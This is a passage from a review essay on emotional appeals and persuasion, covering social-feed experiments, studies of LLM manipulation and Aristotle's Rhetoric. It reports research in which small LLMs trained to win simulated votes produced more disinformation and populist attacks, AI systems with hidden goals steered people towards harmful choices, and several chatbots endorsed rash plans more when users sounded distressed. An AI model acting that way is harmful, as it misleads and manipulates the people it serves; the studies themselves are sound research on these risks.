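The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Moving hostile posts down cut the number people saw by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in short surveys that appeared among the posts and in a questionnaire afterwards.

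| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | 3.2 points more | 2.6 points less |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | 2.1 points more | 2.5 points less |
| Anger, while scrolling (0 to 100) | 5.1 points less | 5.1 points more |
| Sadness, while scrolling (0 to 100) | 3.7 points less | 4.4 points more |
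| Emotions, after the study | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so the hostile posts caused these differences. Participants probably didn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no change in their experience of X. But the effects are small, and the two effects on warmth after the study could plausibly have been close to zero.

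It is less clear that anger made people colder towards the other party. A post that accuses the opposing party of rigging an election arouses anger and also gives the reader a reason to think badly of that party. That reason may remain after the anger has passed, which would fit the finding that coldness outlasted anger. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings. One was open hostility, but the other two were opposition to cooperation and a biased view of politically disputed facts, which people can express calmly. Showing people the same accusation in angry and in neutral wording would separate the effect of the anger from the effect of the accusation itself.

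Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so the feed's ranking could increase hostility simply by showing more politics. Moving the hostile posts had no detectable effect on how often people liked or reposted things or how long they stayed on X, so there is no sign that the added anger led to action on the platform.

### Longer experiments and null results

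Two experiments published in 2026 lasted much longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the ranking on or off had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties or on well-being. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had also found that a chronological feed made no difference to political attitudes.

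These null results are compatible with the effect Piccardi and colleagues found. They removed nearly all hostile posts from the part of the feed people were likely to read, whereas a chronological feed still contains such posts from accounts the user follows. Switching off a whole ranking system also changes many other things, including how much entertainment and news people see.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking changed opinions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched the ranking off did not move back, perhaps because they kept following the same accounts. The researchers did not measure anger, and activists' posts may well be angry. But opinions changed without any detectable increase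 in dislike of the other party, so different information may explain the change better than stronger emotion.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

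They compare the 1.5-point change with the long-term rise in hostility in the United States, which is about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals two and a half years of that rise. That sounds more impressive than 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. With ten main outcomes, at least one result would pass the usual test for significance about 40% of the time even if none of the rankings had any effect, assuming the outcomes were independent. The similarity to Piccardi and colleagues' result makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect might also be larger if a platform changed the feed on phones, which the browser extension could not do.

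Two of the five rankings individually produced a detectable reduction in hostility. One moved thoughtful and compassionate posts up and moved insults and moral outrage down (0.042 standard deviations). The other added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum (0.044). A ranking that only moved the thoughtful posts up had no detectable effect, which suggests that moving outrage down matters, although the difference between the two versions was too small to be sure. The news ranking's effect shows that hostility can also fall when a ranking does not target angry posts.

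### Training a model to win votes

A company or campaign can also use people's reactions to train the model that writes the text. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what this does to two small LLMs, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the election task, the training went as follows:

1. The model received the biography of a real candidate for the United States Congress and wrote two campaign statements.
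2. GPT-4o mini, another LLM, played 20 voters with different personalities. Each one commented on the statements and chose the better one.
3. The researchers kept the statement that most of the simulated voters preferred and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to produce the winning statement. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

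They repeated this with 1,024 biographies, then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new ones. For the social media task, the models wrote posts about news articles for simulated readers. GPT-4o, a larger LLM, checked all the texts for populist language and disinformation. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

| Model | Wins against untrained version, elections | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation | Wins against untrained version, social media | Posts with disinformation |
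|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 26.7% | 5.7% | | 1.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% | 55.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama, untrained | | 23.0% | 5.1% | | 7.8% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% | 52.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

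Populist language and disinformation in campaign statements increased in every version, but only by one to about three statements in a hundred. Disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled for Qwen and fell for Llama. The abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the vote gain is from Llama and the increases are from Qwen. In the Llama version with that gain, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%.

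In one of the paper's examples, a model presented a candidate before training as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The later version names a culprit, as Gemini did when it blamed an out-group. In a milder example, of disinformation, an article reported that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80.

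As with the feeds, selecting for approval seems to have produced hostility that nobody asked for. But the voters and readers were simulated, so the results show what GPT-4o mini picks when it plays a voter. Real voters might find the attack on the left tiresome. The only test with people used sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Nobody measured whether a campaign statement made anyone angry or changed a vote.

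The simulated voters may have preferred statements that were clearer or more specific and only happened to use hostile, populist language. El and Zou could test this by having the voters choose between two statements that differ only in whether they name an enemy. They could also train another model on a randomly chosen statement from each pair to see whether the voters' preferences caused the change, since a model's style can drift when it trains on its own writing.

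### Anger, dislike and undeserved luck

These studies measured little that Aristotle would call indignation, which is pain at someone's undeserved good fortune. Milli and colleagues asked about anger and about hostility to political groups, Piccardi and colleagues about anger and coldness, and Stray and colleagues about coldness and willingness to be friends with people from the other party. A person can dislike the other party without thinking its members are better off than they deserve. One of the rankings by Stray and colleagues moved down posts containing "moral outrage", which comes closer to indignation, but a program detected it from the posts' wording and would count outrage at a cruel remark as much as outrage at a banker's bonus.

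The example of populist language in *Moloch's Bargain* describes an attack on the Constitution, which makes people angry because an attack is a wrong. Populist language could arouse indignation instead if it described an elite living well at the public's expense.

To measure indignation, researchers would have to ask readers whether someone is doing well, whether that person deserves it, and how much this pains them. They would also have to ask whether readers want the person punished, which would indicate anger, and whether they would mind as much if a deserving equal had the same luck, which would indicate envy.

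A simple experiment could use four posts about a landlord who receives a large housing grant. In two, he earned it by repairing his buildings, and in the other two, he got it through a clerical error. One post in each pair also says that he insulted his tenants. If the emotions are as distinct as Aristotle thought, the clerical error should raise indignation and the insult should raise anger. Adding the posts to a feed would then show whether engagement-based ranking favours both equally. It might well favour the insult, because readers can criticise the landlord for it but have little to say to him about a clerical error.

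### Anger that people want

Reducing anger in a feed is not obviously good. If a landlord has evicted tenants illegally, anger is appropriate, and an honest post that arouses it is not manipulative by Noggle's test. Anger also includes a wish to do something about the wrong, so people who never see such posts may do nothing about it. Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy and aim to make it more constructive. But a program that moves morally outraged posts down the feed relies on their wording, which seldom shows whether an accusation is true, so it could hide a tenant's justified complaint along with a politician's invented one.

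Users may also want some of this anger. Milli and colleagues found that people wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than the latest tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). They also cite a survey in which American adults said platforms amplify negative and divisive posts but should not. Yet in Twitter's own earlier tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it.

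Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's own ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both. These attacks became much rarer when, among tweets that people wanted equally, the researchers ranked those hostile to opponents lower. Many users seem to object to hostility mostly when it is aimed at their own side, but they don't insist on seeing their opponents attacked.

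Stray and colleagues' test of new rankings also suggests that users may not miss the outrage. On average, people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse with the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down caused no detectable drop.

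## How the effects are measured and what the measures miss

Milli and colleagues asked people how angry a tweet made them right after they read it. Few studies of chatbots do anything similar. Researchers have workable ways to count appeals in a text and to record what people do afterwards, but they seldom ask about the emotion that is supposed to connect the two. Tracing how a message leads to lasting change requires separate measures of the appeal, feeling, judgement, action and duration, and each measure has its own errors.

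### Finding the appeal in the text

The simplest automatic method is to count emotional words from a list, as Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues did. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* compared a widely used program that does this, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), with human coders. The 2015 version classed 6.1% of all words as emotional, while the coders classed 1.8%. Its scores for anger correlated with the coders' scores at 0.51, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in the coders' scores.

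*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines word lists with simple rules to score 55 features of a text, such as threats and deadlines. For most features, the score is 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so one more threat barely raises the score of a text already full of them. When people compared a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one, they agreed with the index about which showed the feature more strongly in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. Texts with middling scores would be harder to tell apart. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the index handles irony, sarcasm and implicit framing poorly.

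Human readers disagree about what counts as an emotional appeal. In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 355 college-educated people and had them rate arguments. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.15 for emotional appeals on a five-point scale and 0.31 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

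An LLM's ratings of emotional appeals correlated at 0.43 with the human consensus, higher than the 0.26 correlation between one person's ratings and the consensus of the others. Both correlations were lower than those for moral, causal or evidence-based arguments. The categories also fit Aristotle's emotions badly. Ji and colleagues count fear and sadness as emotional but put appeals to justice under "moral", so an appeal to indignation could go under either. They name indignation as an emotion that later research might treat separately.

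Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) also favour LLMs in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They found that GPT accurately detected psychological features of texts in 12 languages, and they describe word lists as often less accurate than newer methods. But they judged accuracy against human labels, so their result depends on how good those labels are.

The Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) had the same difficulty. Its LLM judge was much less reliable on hard examples than on clear ones. When the judge found a cue in a hard example, the human labellers agreed 70% of the time. The judge rarely found a cue when Gemini had no position to defend, so it probably flagged little harmless text by mistake. Most of its errors are therefore likely to be in borderline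 cases, such as a strongly worded warning about a real danger.

Some researchers skip this step and record only what they told the LLM to do, which can mislead. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), LLMs rewrote faulty arguments to make them more emotional, and readers rated the emotional appeal of both versions. Thirty of the 32 combinations of model and method scored higher than the originals, which averaged −0.45. But Llama 3.3 70B, told to use vivid language, scored −0.59, so its arguments seemed less emotional than the originals.

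### Asking people what they felt

Researchers usually measure feelings with rating scales. They can't check a scale's error directly, because there is no independent record of how sorry a person felt, so they can only check that the answers are consistent. In their farewell experiment, De Freitas and colleagues used three statements for each feeling ("I felt angry", "I felt aggravated" and "I felt mad" for anger). The internal consistency of the four scales was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. People therefore answered similar statements similarly, but they would also do this if they misremembered the feeling.

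The results can depend on when people are asked how they feel. If Piccardi and colleagues had used only the questionnaire after their feed experiment, they would have missed the anger that people reported while scrolling. Asking early has a drawback too, because someone who has just rated their pity may start to wonder whether the message was meant to arouse it.

Researchers also sometimes ask how emotional a message seems. This differs from asking how it makes the reader feel, because a reader can see that a message is sad without feeling sad. Milli and colleagues asked both questions.

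Bodily signals, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat, can show that a person is aroused without relying on their memory or ability to find the right word, but fear, anger and excitement can all produce these signals. Software that reads faces has a similar problem, since a person may frown in concentration or smile out of embarrassment. The experiment with the tortured toy dinosaur was more informative because it combined bodily signals with viewers' own reports. Sensors are hard to use with thousands of people at home, which is probably why large online experiments rely on ratings.

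### Judgements, actions and follow-ups

Researchers usually measure a judgement by asking for the same rating before and after a message. The change is hard to interpret without a control group, because people may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the message. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, surveyed 62 students before and after they read a text by ChatGPT about care robots or the four-day week. Ethical concerns often persisted or grew, but no group answered both surveys without reading a text. The students also knew the aims of the study, and being asked about care robots twice could alone make someone more worried about them.

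A rating scale also can't record change beyond its ends, so a person who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, however good the argument. Gong and colleagues left out people with extreme starting views for this reason when they analysed a set of opinion ratings, so their result doesn't cover the most committed people.

Finding an argument convincing is also different from changing one's mind. Gong and colleagues used their 55 text features to predict both. They correctly predicted which of two arguments readers found more convincing 77.5% of the time. For replies on r/changemyview, they correctly predicted whether the member had awarded a delta only 58.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The words of a message are thus a fairly poor predictor of whether it will change a particular person's mind.

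Actions seem to be stronger evidence than ratings, but how strong depends on the effort or money they require. The petition in the DeepMind experiment was anonymous and free to sign. Akbulut and colleagues then asked the signers whether they felt strongly enough to write a short statement of support, which takes effort and is probably a better sign of conviction. People could give away their bonus in steps of 10%, but the main analysis counted only whether they gave, so a gift of 30p counted the same as one of £3. Time spent in a conversation is even harder to interpret, as the hostile and polite replies to Jessie showed.

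Few of these studies checked whether an effect lasted. People who return for a follow-up may differ from those who don't. If people annoyed by a message are less likely to answer the second survey, its effect will seem more durable than it was. Returning participants may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent.

### The missing middle

The table shows which links several of the main studies measured. A dash means that the study's main results include no such measure.

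| Study | Appeal in the text | Feeling | Judgement | Action | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues, robot's plea | Fixed by the researchers | Reasons given afterwards by people who left the robot on | – | Leaving the robot on, hesitation | – |
| De Freitas and colleagues, farewells | Fixed by the researchers | Four feelings, rated after the chat | – | Seconds, messages, words | – |
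| Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation | LLM judge, policy only | – | Rating from 0 to 100 | Petition, request for advice, money | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Instruction to the LLM, measurements from transcripts | Rating of how far the persuader aroused emotion | – | Money | Money, after about four and a half months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Instruction to the LLM | Ratings of thoughts and feelings | Attitudes | Signature, money | – |
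| University of Zurich, r/changemyview | LLM labels, added later by Jaidka and Ahmed | – | Delta | – | – |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter | Readers' ratings of the author's emotions | Rated after each tweet | Views of political groups | – | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | LLM scores for hostile attitudes | Rated while scrolling | Warmth towards the other party | Likes, reposts, time on X | Questionnaire after the study |

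The two feed studies provide the best measurements of feeling, because participants answered questions within moments of reading, but people wrote most of the posts. The DeepMind and Reddit studies used messages written by AI systems but measured nothing between the text and the outcome. The very large British experiments on facts and stories have nearly the same gap.

When researchers haven't measured what people felt in the moment, they tend either to correlate the cues in the text with the outcome or to ask about feelings afterwards and run a mediation analysis. Both methods can give a wrong answer even with a large sample and accurate instruments.

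### When the chatbot chooses whom to frighten

Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 people, half of them receptive to its position and half resistant. Whatever it writes, 40% of the receptive people and 10% of the resistant ones change their beliefs. It appeals to fear with 20% of the receptive people, who mostly agree early on, and with 60% of the resistant ones, after its other arguments have failed.

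| | Conversations with fear | Beliefs changed | Conversations without fear | Beliefs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| Resistant | 300 | 30 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 70 (17.5%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |

Beliefs changed in 17.5% of the conversations with appeals to fear and 30% of those without, although the appeals to fear had no effect. The correlation between fear and belief change is −0.14, which would easily pass the usual test of significance with 1,000 conversations. A larger sample would make the wrong conclusion, that appeals to fear reduce belief change, look more certain.

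Fear could look harmful even if it had helped. If it had raised the rate of change by five points in both groups, beliefs would have changed in 22.5% of the conversations with fear, still well below 30%. The same mechanism can make a cue look more effective than it is when a chatbot uses it mostly with people who already agree.

The correlations between cues and outcomes in the DeepMind study are open to this objection, because Gemini chose its own cues. In the invented example, comparing conversations within each group would solve the problem, since beliefs change at the same rate there with or without fear. In practice, nobody knows who is receptive. A person's first rating helps a little, but two people who both start at 30 out of 100 may differ greatly in how willing they are to listen. Random assignment works without this knowledge. If the chatbot in the example used fear with a randomly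 chosen half of each group, beliefs would change in 25% of conversations both with and without fear.

A partial remedy is to compare different messages to the same person. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) paired replies to posts on r/changemyview, one that had won a delta and one that had not. Both replies in a pair answered the same member, so differences in members' receptiveness could not explain which reply won. LLMs rated the replies on eight features, and a statistical model used the ratings to pick the winners. Its best version was right 83% of the time. The most useful features were willingness to share the reply and "epistemic emotion", the researchers' term for states such as curiosity and surprise.

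That still doesn't show that curiosity changed anyone's mind. A reply with a better argument is probably also more interesting, and the LLMs rated the texts, not the members' feelings.

### What mediation analysis takes for granted

Suppose a needy farewell raises average guilt by 10 points out of 100 and, among people who received the same farewell, each additional point of guilt is associated with 0.03 more messages. Mediation analysis multiplies the two numbers and attributes 0.3 additional messages per person to guilt.

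Only the first number is based on random assignment. If soft-hearted people feel guiltier than others and are also slower to end any conversation, guilt will be correlated with more messages even if it has no effect, and the 0.3 will be spurious. The method gives the right answer only if nothing else influences both the feeling and the action, or if the analyst has measured and adjusted for everything that does.

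Measurement error can also hide an effect. If people report their guilt carelessly, the link between guilt and messages will look weaker than it is. So the finding that guilt did not explain why people stayed with Jessie doesn't prove that guilt had no effect.

When people rate their feelings after acting, the ratings may be explanations of what they did rather than records of what caused it. De Freitas and colleagues asked about feelings only once the conversation had ended, up to ten minutes after Jessie's reply. Someone who had stayed to chat might look for a reason and settle on curiosity, and someone who had typed an angry retort might conclude that they must have been angry.

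Random assignment doesn't show whether curiosity made people stay or staying made them report curiosity. If "I want to say one more thing" kept people only because leaving mid-conversation seemed rude, and staying then led them to report curiosity, the group that received that farewell would still report more curiosity than the control group. People who reported more curiosity would also still have stayed longer, as the researchers expected.

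Asking a single question before people can reply or leave would establish the order of events. Varying the feeling itself would be better still. For instance, the researchers could tell half the participants beforehand what the "one more thing" would be. If those people left much sooner, curiosity would be the likely reason the others stayed.

### An experiment that would separate emotion from information

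A stronger test would keep the information constant and change only the appeal. With the eviction of Ana Reyes, it could go as follows:

1. The researchers write one list of facts, including the broken hip, the missed rent and the half-packed boxes. They turn it into a plain report and a moving account of the same length.
2. Other readers check that both versions contain the same facts and seem equally credible. Gong and colleagues suggest using their index for a similar check, to make sure that only the intended features of a text differ.
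3. A computer randomly decides which version each participant reads, so neither the researchers nor a chatbot can choose whom to move.
4. Participants rate how sorry, afraid and angry they feel before they judge the eviction. A randomly chosen part of each group skips these questions, to show whether asking them changes the later answers.
5. Everyone judges the eviction and can then sign a real petition.
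6. A month later, the researchers ask for the judgement again and check whether equal numbers from both groups have dropped out.

If the moving account increased pity but not signatures, pity would have made little difference to what people did. If it increased both, the emotional telling would have worked without extra facts. Something else about the telling, such as being easier to remember, might still explain the result, but there would be far fewer possible explanations than there are now.

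The experiment would need to be large, because emotion had only a small advantage over plain facts in the petition study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 36% versus 40% of people signing, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. Live conversations would be harder to study, because an LLM that tries to be moving may also add new facts. Researchers would have to count the claims in each group's transcripts and compare them.

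*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used an LLM to raise or lower the emotion in English and German arguments while preserving their meaning, then compared how convincing people found the versions. In more than half of the cases, the change in emotion didn't affect people's judgement. When it did, more emotion helped more often than it hurt. This is consistent with the chatbot experiments, in which emotional instructions gave little or no advantage. But the study measured only how convincing people found the arguments, not whether they changed their opinions or acted.

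Raffini and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that also compared emotional and other influence, this time in conversations with 233 people. Participants talked to a neutral assistant, an AI system with a hidden goal, or one that also had psychological strategies for manipulating them. Both manipulative systems led people towards harmful choices more often than the neutral one did, and the hidden goal alone had a substantial effect. But the systems chose their own arguments, so the facts they presented differed along with the emotion.

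*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* examines how emotion affects a reader's reasoning. It found that people were worse at recognising fallacies when an LLM had given the faulty argument an emotional framing. This is consistent with the view, in the tradition of Petty and Cacioppo, that emotion leads people to weigh arguments less carefully. But the result could also arise if emotional wording made readers more willing to accept any argument, sound or not. To rule that out, the same readers would also have to judge sound arguments with the same framing. If emotion makes them less careful, they should become worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

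## How chatbot users differ from the audiences of speeches

People worried that emotion spoils a listener's reasoning long before these experiments. Aristotle opens the *Rhetoric* by complaining that earlier handbooks on speaking covered little except how to put a judge into a certain frame of mind. He writes that arousing pity or anger has nothing to do with the essential facts, and that a litigant only has to show that something did or did not happen. As part of this complaint, he compares an angry or pitying judge to a warped carpenter's rule. A carpenter with a bent rule cuts every plank wrong and doesn't notice, because he checks the planks with the same rule.

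Aristotle had particular listeners in mind. Chatbot users differ from them in ways that could make emotional appeals either stronger or weaker.

### Juries and assemblies in Athens

An Athenian jury usually had 201 to 501 male citizens over thirty, with no judge to guide them. They heard the accuser and the accused speak for a fixed time each, then voted by secret ballot without discussing the case. A trial took a day at most. Some defendants brought their weeping children into court. Aristophanes mocked this custom in his comedy *Wasps*, in which a dog stands trial and its puppies plead for it. The assembly was larger, often several thousand citizens. They heard rival speakers on matters such as war and usually voted by raising their hands.

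Aristotle thought jurors were easier to mislead than members of the assembly. Citizens in the assembly decide about their own vital interests, so they notice when a speaker goes off topic. Jurors decide about other people's affairs and may give in to the speakers instead of judging between them. Aristotle therefore approved of courts such as the Areopagus, which forbade irrelevant speaking. Since he later explains in detail how to arouse pity and anger, scholars have long argued about whether he contradicts himself or objects only to appeals that are irrelevant to the case.

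Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job is more like a citizen in the assembly than a juror, and by Aristotle's reasoning should be hard to mislead. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked 106 Americans to name a real decision they faced, such as whether to move to a less stressful job, and GPT-5 argued against whichever side they leaned towards. These people changed their minds more than a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. So a personal stake doesn't make people immune to persuasion, although judging by the reported numbers, the control group had only nine members. The comparison also doesn't show whether people resist more when the decision is their own.

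### Types of people and individuals

A speaker who faced 500 jurors could not know each of them. Aristotle compares rhetoric with medicine, which studies what will cure a class of patients rather than an individual such as Socrates. He therefore describes types of listener, including the young, the old and those in their prime.

Aristotle describes young men as hot-tempered, and as quick to trust because people have not yet cheated them often. They pity others readily because they think everyone is honest and so cannot deserve to suffer. Old men, in his account, have been deceived many times, so they are suspicious and fearful and add "perhaps" to everything they say. They also feel pity, but out of weakness, because they imagine that any misfortune could easily happen to them. He says men in their prime judge people correctly, and he puts the body's prime at thirty to thirty-five and the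 mind's at about forty-nine.

A volunteer with a petition for Ana Reyes could use these sketches by stressing her honesty to young neighbours and telling old ones how easily anybody could fall on those stairs. But the sketches are generalisations rather than findings, and the experiment with the rigged game detected no difference between older and younger adults in how emotion affected their willingness to buy.

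An LLM can adapt its message to one person instead of a type of person, but it is less clear that this makes the message more persuasive. On r/changemyview, replies that took account of a member's age, politics and other characteristics won about as many deltas, which members award for changing their view, as replies that did not. But those characteristics were guesses about what type of person the member was. A user who tells a chatbot over several evenings about a quarrel with her sister reveals much more about herself, and the Reddit experiment didn't test the effect of that kind of knowledge.

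### Alone and without an opponent

A juror who heard a defendant's children crying could also see how the men beside him reacted. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* argues that this kind of visibility is essential to the emotions Aristotle describes. It points out that Aristotle thinks a slight makes people angrier if it happens in front of their rivals or people whose admiration they want. Shame also depends on what others may think.

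If that is right, an insult from a chatbot should cause less anger than the same insult in public, because nobody else hears it. Pity could be stronger, since nobody else is there to see the user give in to a silly plea or to scoff at it. But people don't behave entirely as if they were alone with a machine, judging by the polite goodbyes many of them said to Jessie.

Aristotle expected a lone listener to be harder to manipulate than a crowd. He likens speeches for large crowds to painted stage scenery, which needs no fine detail because people see it from a distance. A single judge can take in the whole case and see what is relevant, which leaves "very little room for rhetorical artifices". The petition experiment is consistent with this, since an instruction to arouse emotion had little or no advantage over one to give facts, but it doesn't test the claim because nobody made the same appeals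 to a crowd. An experimenter could test it by showing the same plea to people on their own and to groups in a shared chat where members see each other's reactions.

The lack of an opponent may matter more. In court, the prosecutor could answer a plea for pity, but a chatbot user has to think of the counterargument, ask for it or look for it elsewhere.

People do seem to reconsider without an opponent. Moore and colleagues had participants rate their belief after each of GPT-5's messages. One group of 44 people barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs about eleven times as much on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly reversed the change. They may have thought of objections, or their early ratings may have been hasty.

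In the same study, emotional appeals had no clear overall association with persuasion, although people in the group that moved further tended to have received more of them. GPT-5 chose its own appeals, so this pattern has the same weakness as the correlations between Gemini's cues and changes of belief. Researchers could also have a second chatbot answer the first, to study whether an opponent's reply would remove the effect of an emotional appeal.

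### When the user's distress changes the advice

A speech is meant to pass emotion from the speaker to the audience. In a chatbot conversation, the user's emotion can also change what the chatbot writes.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested this with scripted users who were about to do something rash. One was a 29-year-old office worker who wanted to become a full-time writer and had about 500 followers, $75 a month from essays and six months of savings. Another wanted to borrow money for an online shop after one profitable month, and a third wanted to move abroad without a job or a visa plan.

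Each user had three versions. One gave all the facts in a single message, and a neutral version spread them over several messages. The distressed version added burnout, loneliness and desperation to the neutral one, with lines such as "I can only breathe when I write". At the end, every user asked whether the plan was a good choice and then demanded to hear that it would be fine. The researchers ran 324 conversations with six models. Without being told the version, an LLM judge scored how strongly the replies endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

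The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the neutral version and 31.5 for the distressed one. The gap between the first two could be due to chance, so the length of the conversation probably mattered less than the distress. The effect differed a good deal between models:

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
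| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

The increase was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, whose score fell slightly. Shin and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 responded to signs of distress with more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company but behaved differently, so a user can't infer a model's reaction from its maker. A user can't infer it from price either, since one of the expensive models had the largest increase.

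A much kinder tone could account for a large part of the 12.9-point rise, even if the advice stayed the same. The judge rated eight items from 0 to 4, including encouragement, praise and supportive tone as well as warnings about risk, and a single item that rises from 0 to 4 adds 12.5 points to the total. Most people would want an adviser to be kinder to someone who is desperate. The result is more worrying if the models also left out warnings.

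The distressed version also contained more information. Shin and colleagues kept the objective facts identical, but burnout is itself a reason to leave a job, so a sensible friend who learned of it might object less to the plan even if they weren't trying to please.

The distressed average of 31.5 is well below the middle of the scale, so it doesn't mean that the models usually told people to go ahead. But two human coders scored the replies they checked about 24 points higher than the LLM judge did, which would put that average slightly above the middle. The increase is more certain than the level, because the coders' rankings mostly agreed with the judge's and a second LLM judge found a similar rise, of 13.9 points.

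Athenian speakers also had to consider their audience's mood, since an angry assembly could shout them down. A chatbot conversation could differ by creating a loop in which a distressed user receives encouragement, becomes more confident and asks for more. The experiment could not show such a loop because the users' lines were fixed in advance.

The scripts do show another difference between chatbot users and jurors. Unlike a juror, who has to listen to whoever is on trial, a chatbot user chooses the subject and can even ask for an emotional message, as in "Just tell me it'll be fine". By Noggle's test, such reassurance can still be manipulative, because a plan that will probably fail doesn't warrant confidence even if the user asked for it, though the user is then partly responsible for the reassurance.

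### A speaker with no past

The speakers Aristotle described were people their audiences could see, with families and obvious interests. Everyone in court knew that the defendant wanted an acquittal. A chatbot has no life outside the conversation and no obvious stake in the user's decision, but the company behind it may have one. The maker of a companion app, for example, has a stake if it earns more from longer chats.

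In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Hinton (2025) asks how a machine can have ethos, the credibility that comes from seeming wise, good and well-disposed. Aristotle considered character almost the most effective means of persuasion, but he held that the speech itself should create it, not the speaker's prior reputation. Hinton points out that character in this sense is always a product of skill, so a machine can have it too. He calls the people who make and control the machine its "zero persona", because their choices shape what it writes while they stay out of sight.

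The scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra gives the makers' reputation a great deal of weight, but Hinton expects users to forget it, just as a carmaker's reputation means little to someone who has driven the car for years. Hinton notes that the share price of Google's parent company fell by more than 7% in a day after Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about a telescope, yet the public went on relying on chatbots. Convenience could explain their continued use just as well. In the experiment on misconceptions about economics, ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had reason to think it biased, so reputation can matter, at least in a short conversation.

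Chatbots seem to gain little from claiming authority. In 32 conversations with GPT-5, Moore and colleagues found that people changed their minds less when the model relied more on ethos, for instance by saying "an ER doctor told me". That result was barely statistically significant, but they found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. People may find it hard to believe a program that says a doctor told it something.

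Several experiments have tested whether people respond differently when they know that the speaker is a machine. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), about 930 people rated relationship advice written by a human or an AI system. The advice was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or given no author, and the labels were sometimes false. The researchers expected an AI label to lower ratings of overall quality, emotional empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and motivational empathy (wanting to help), but not cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels).

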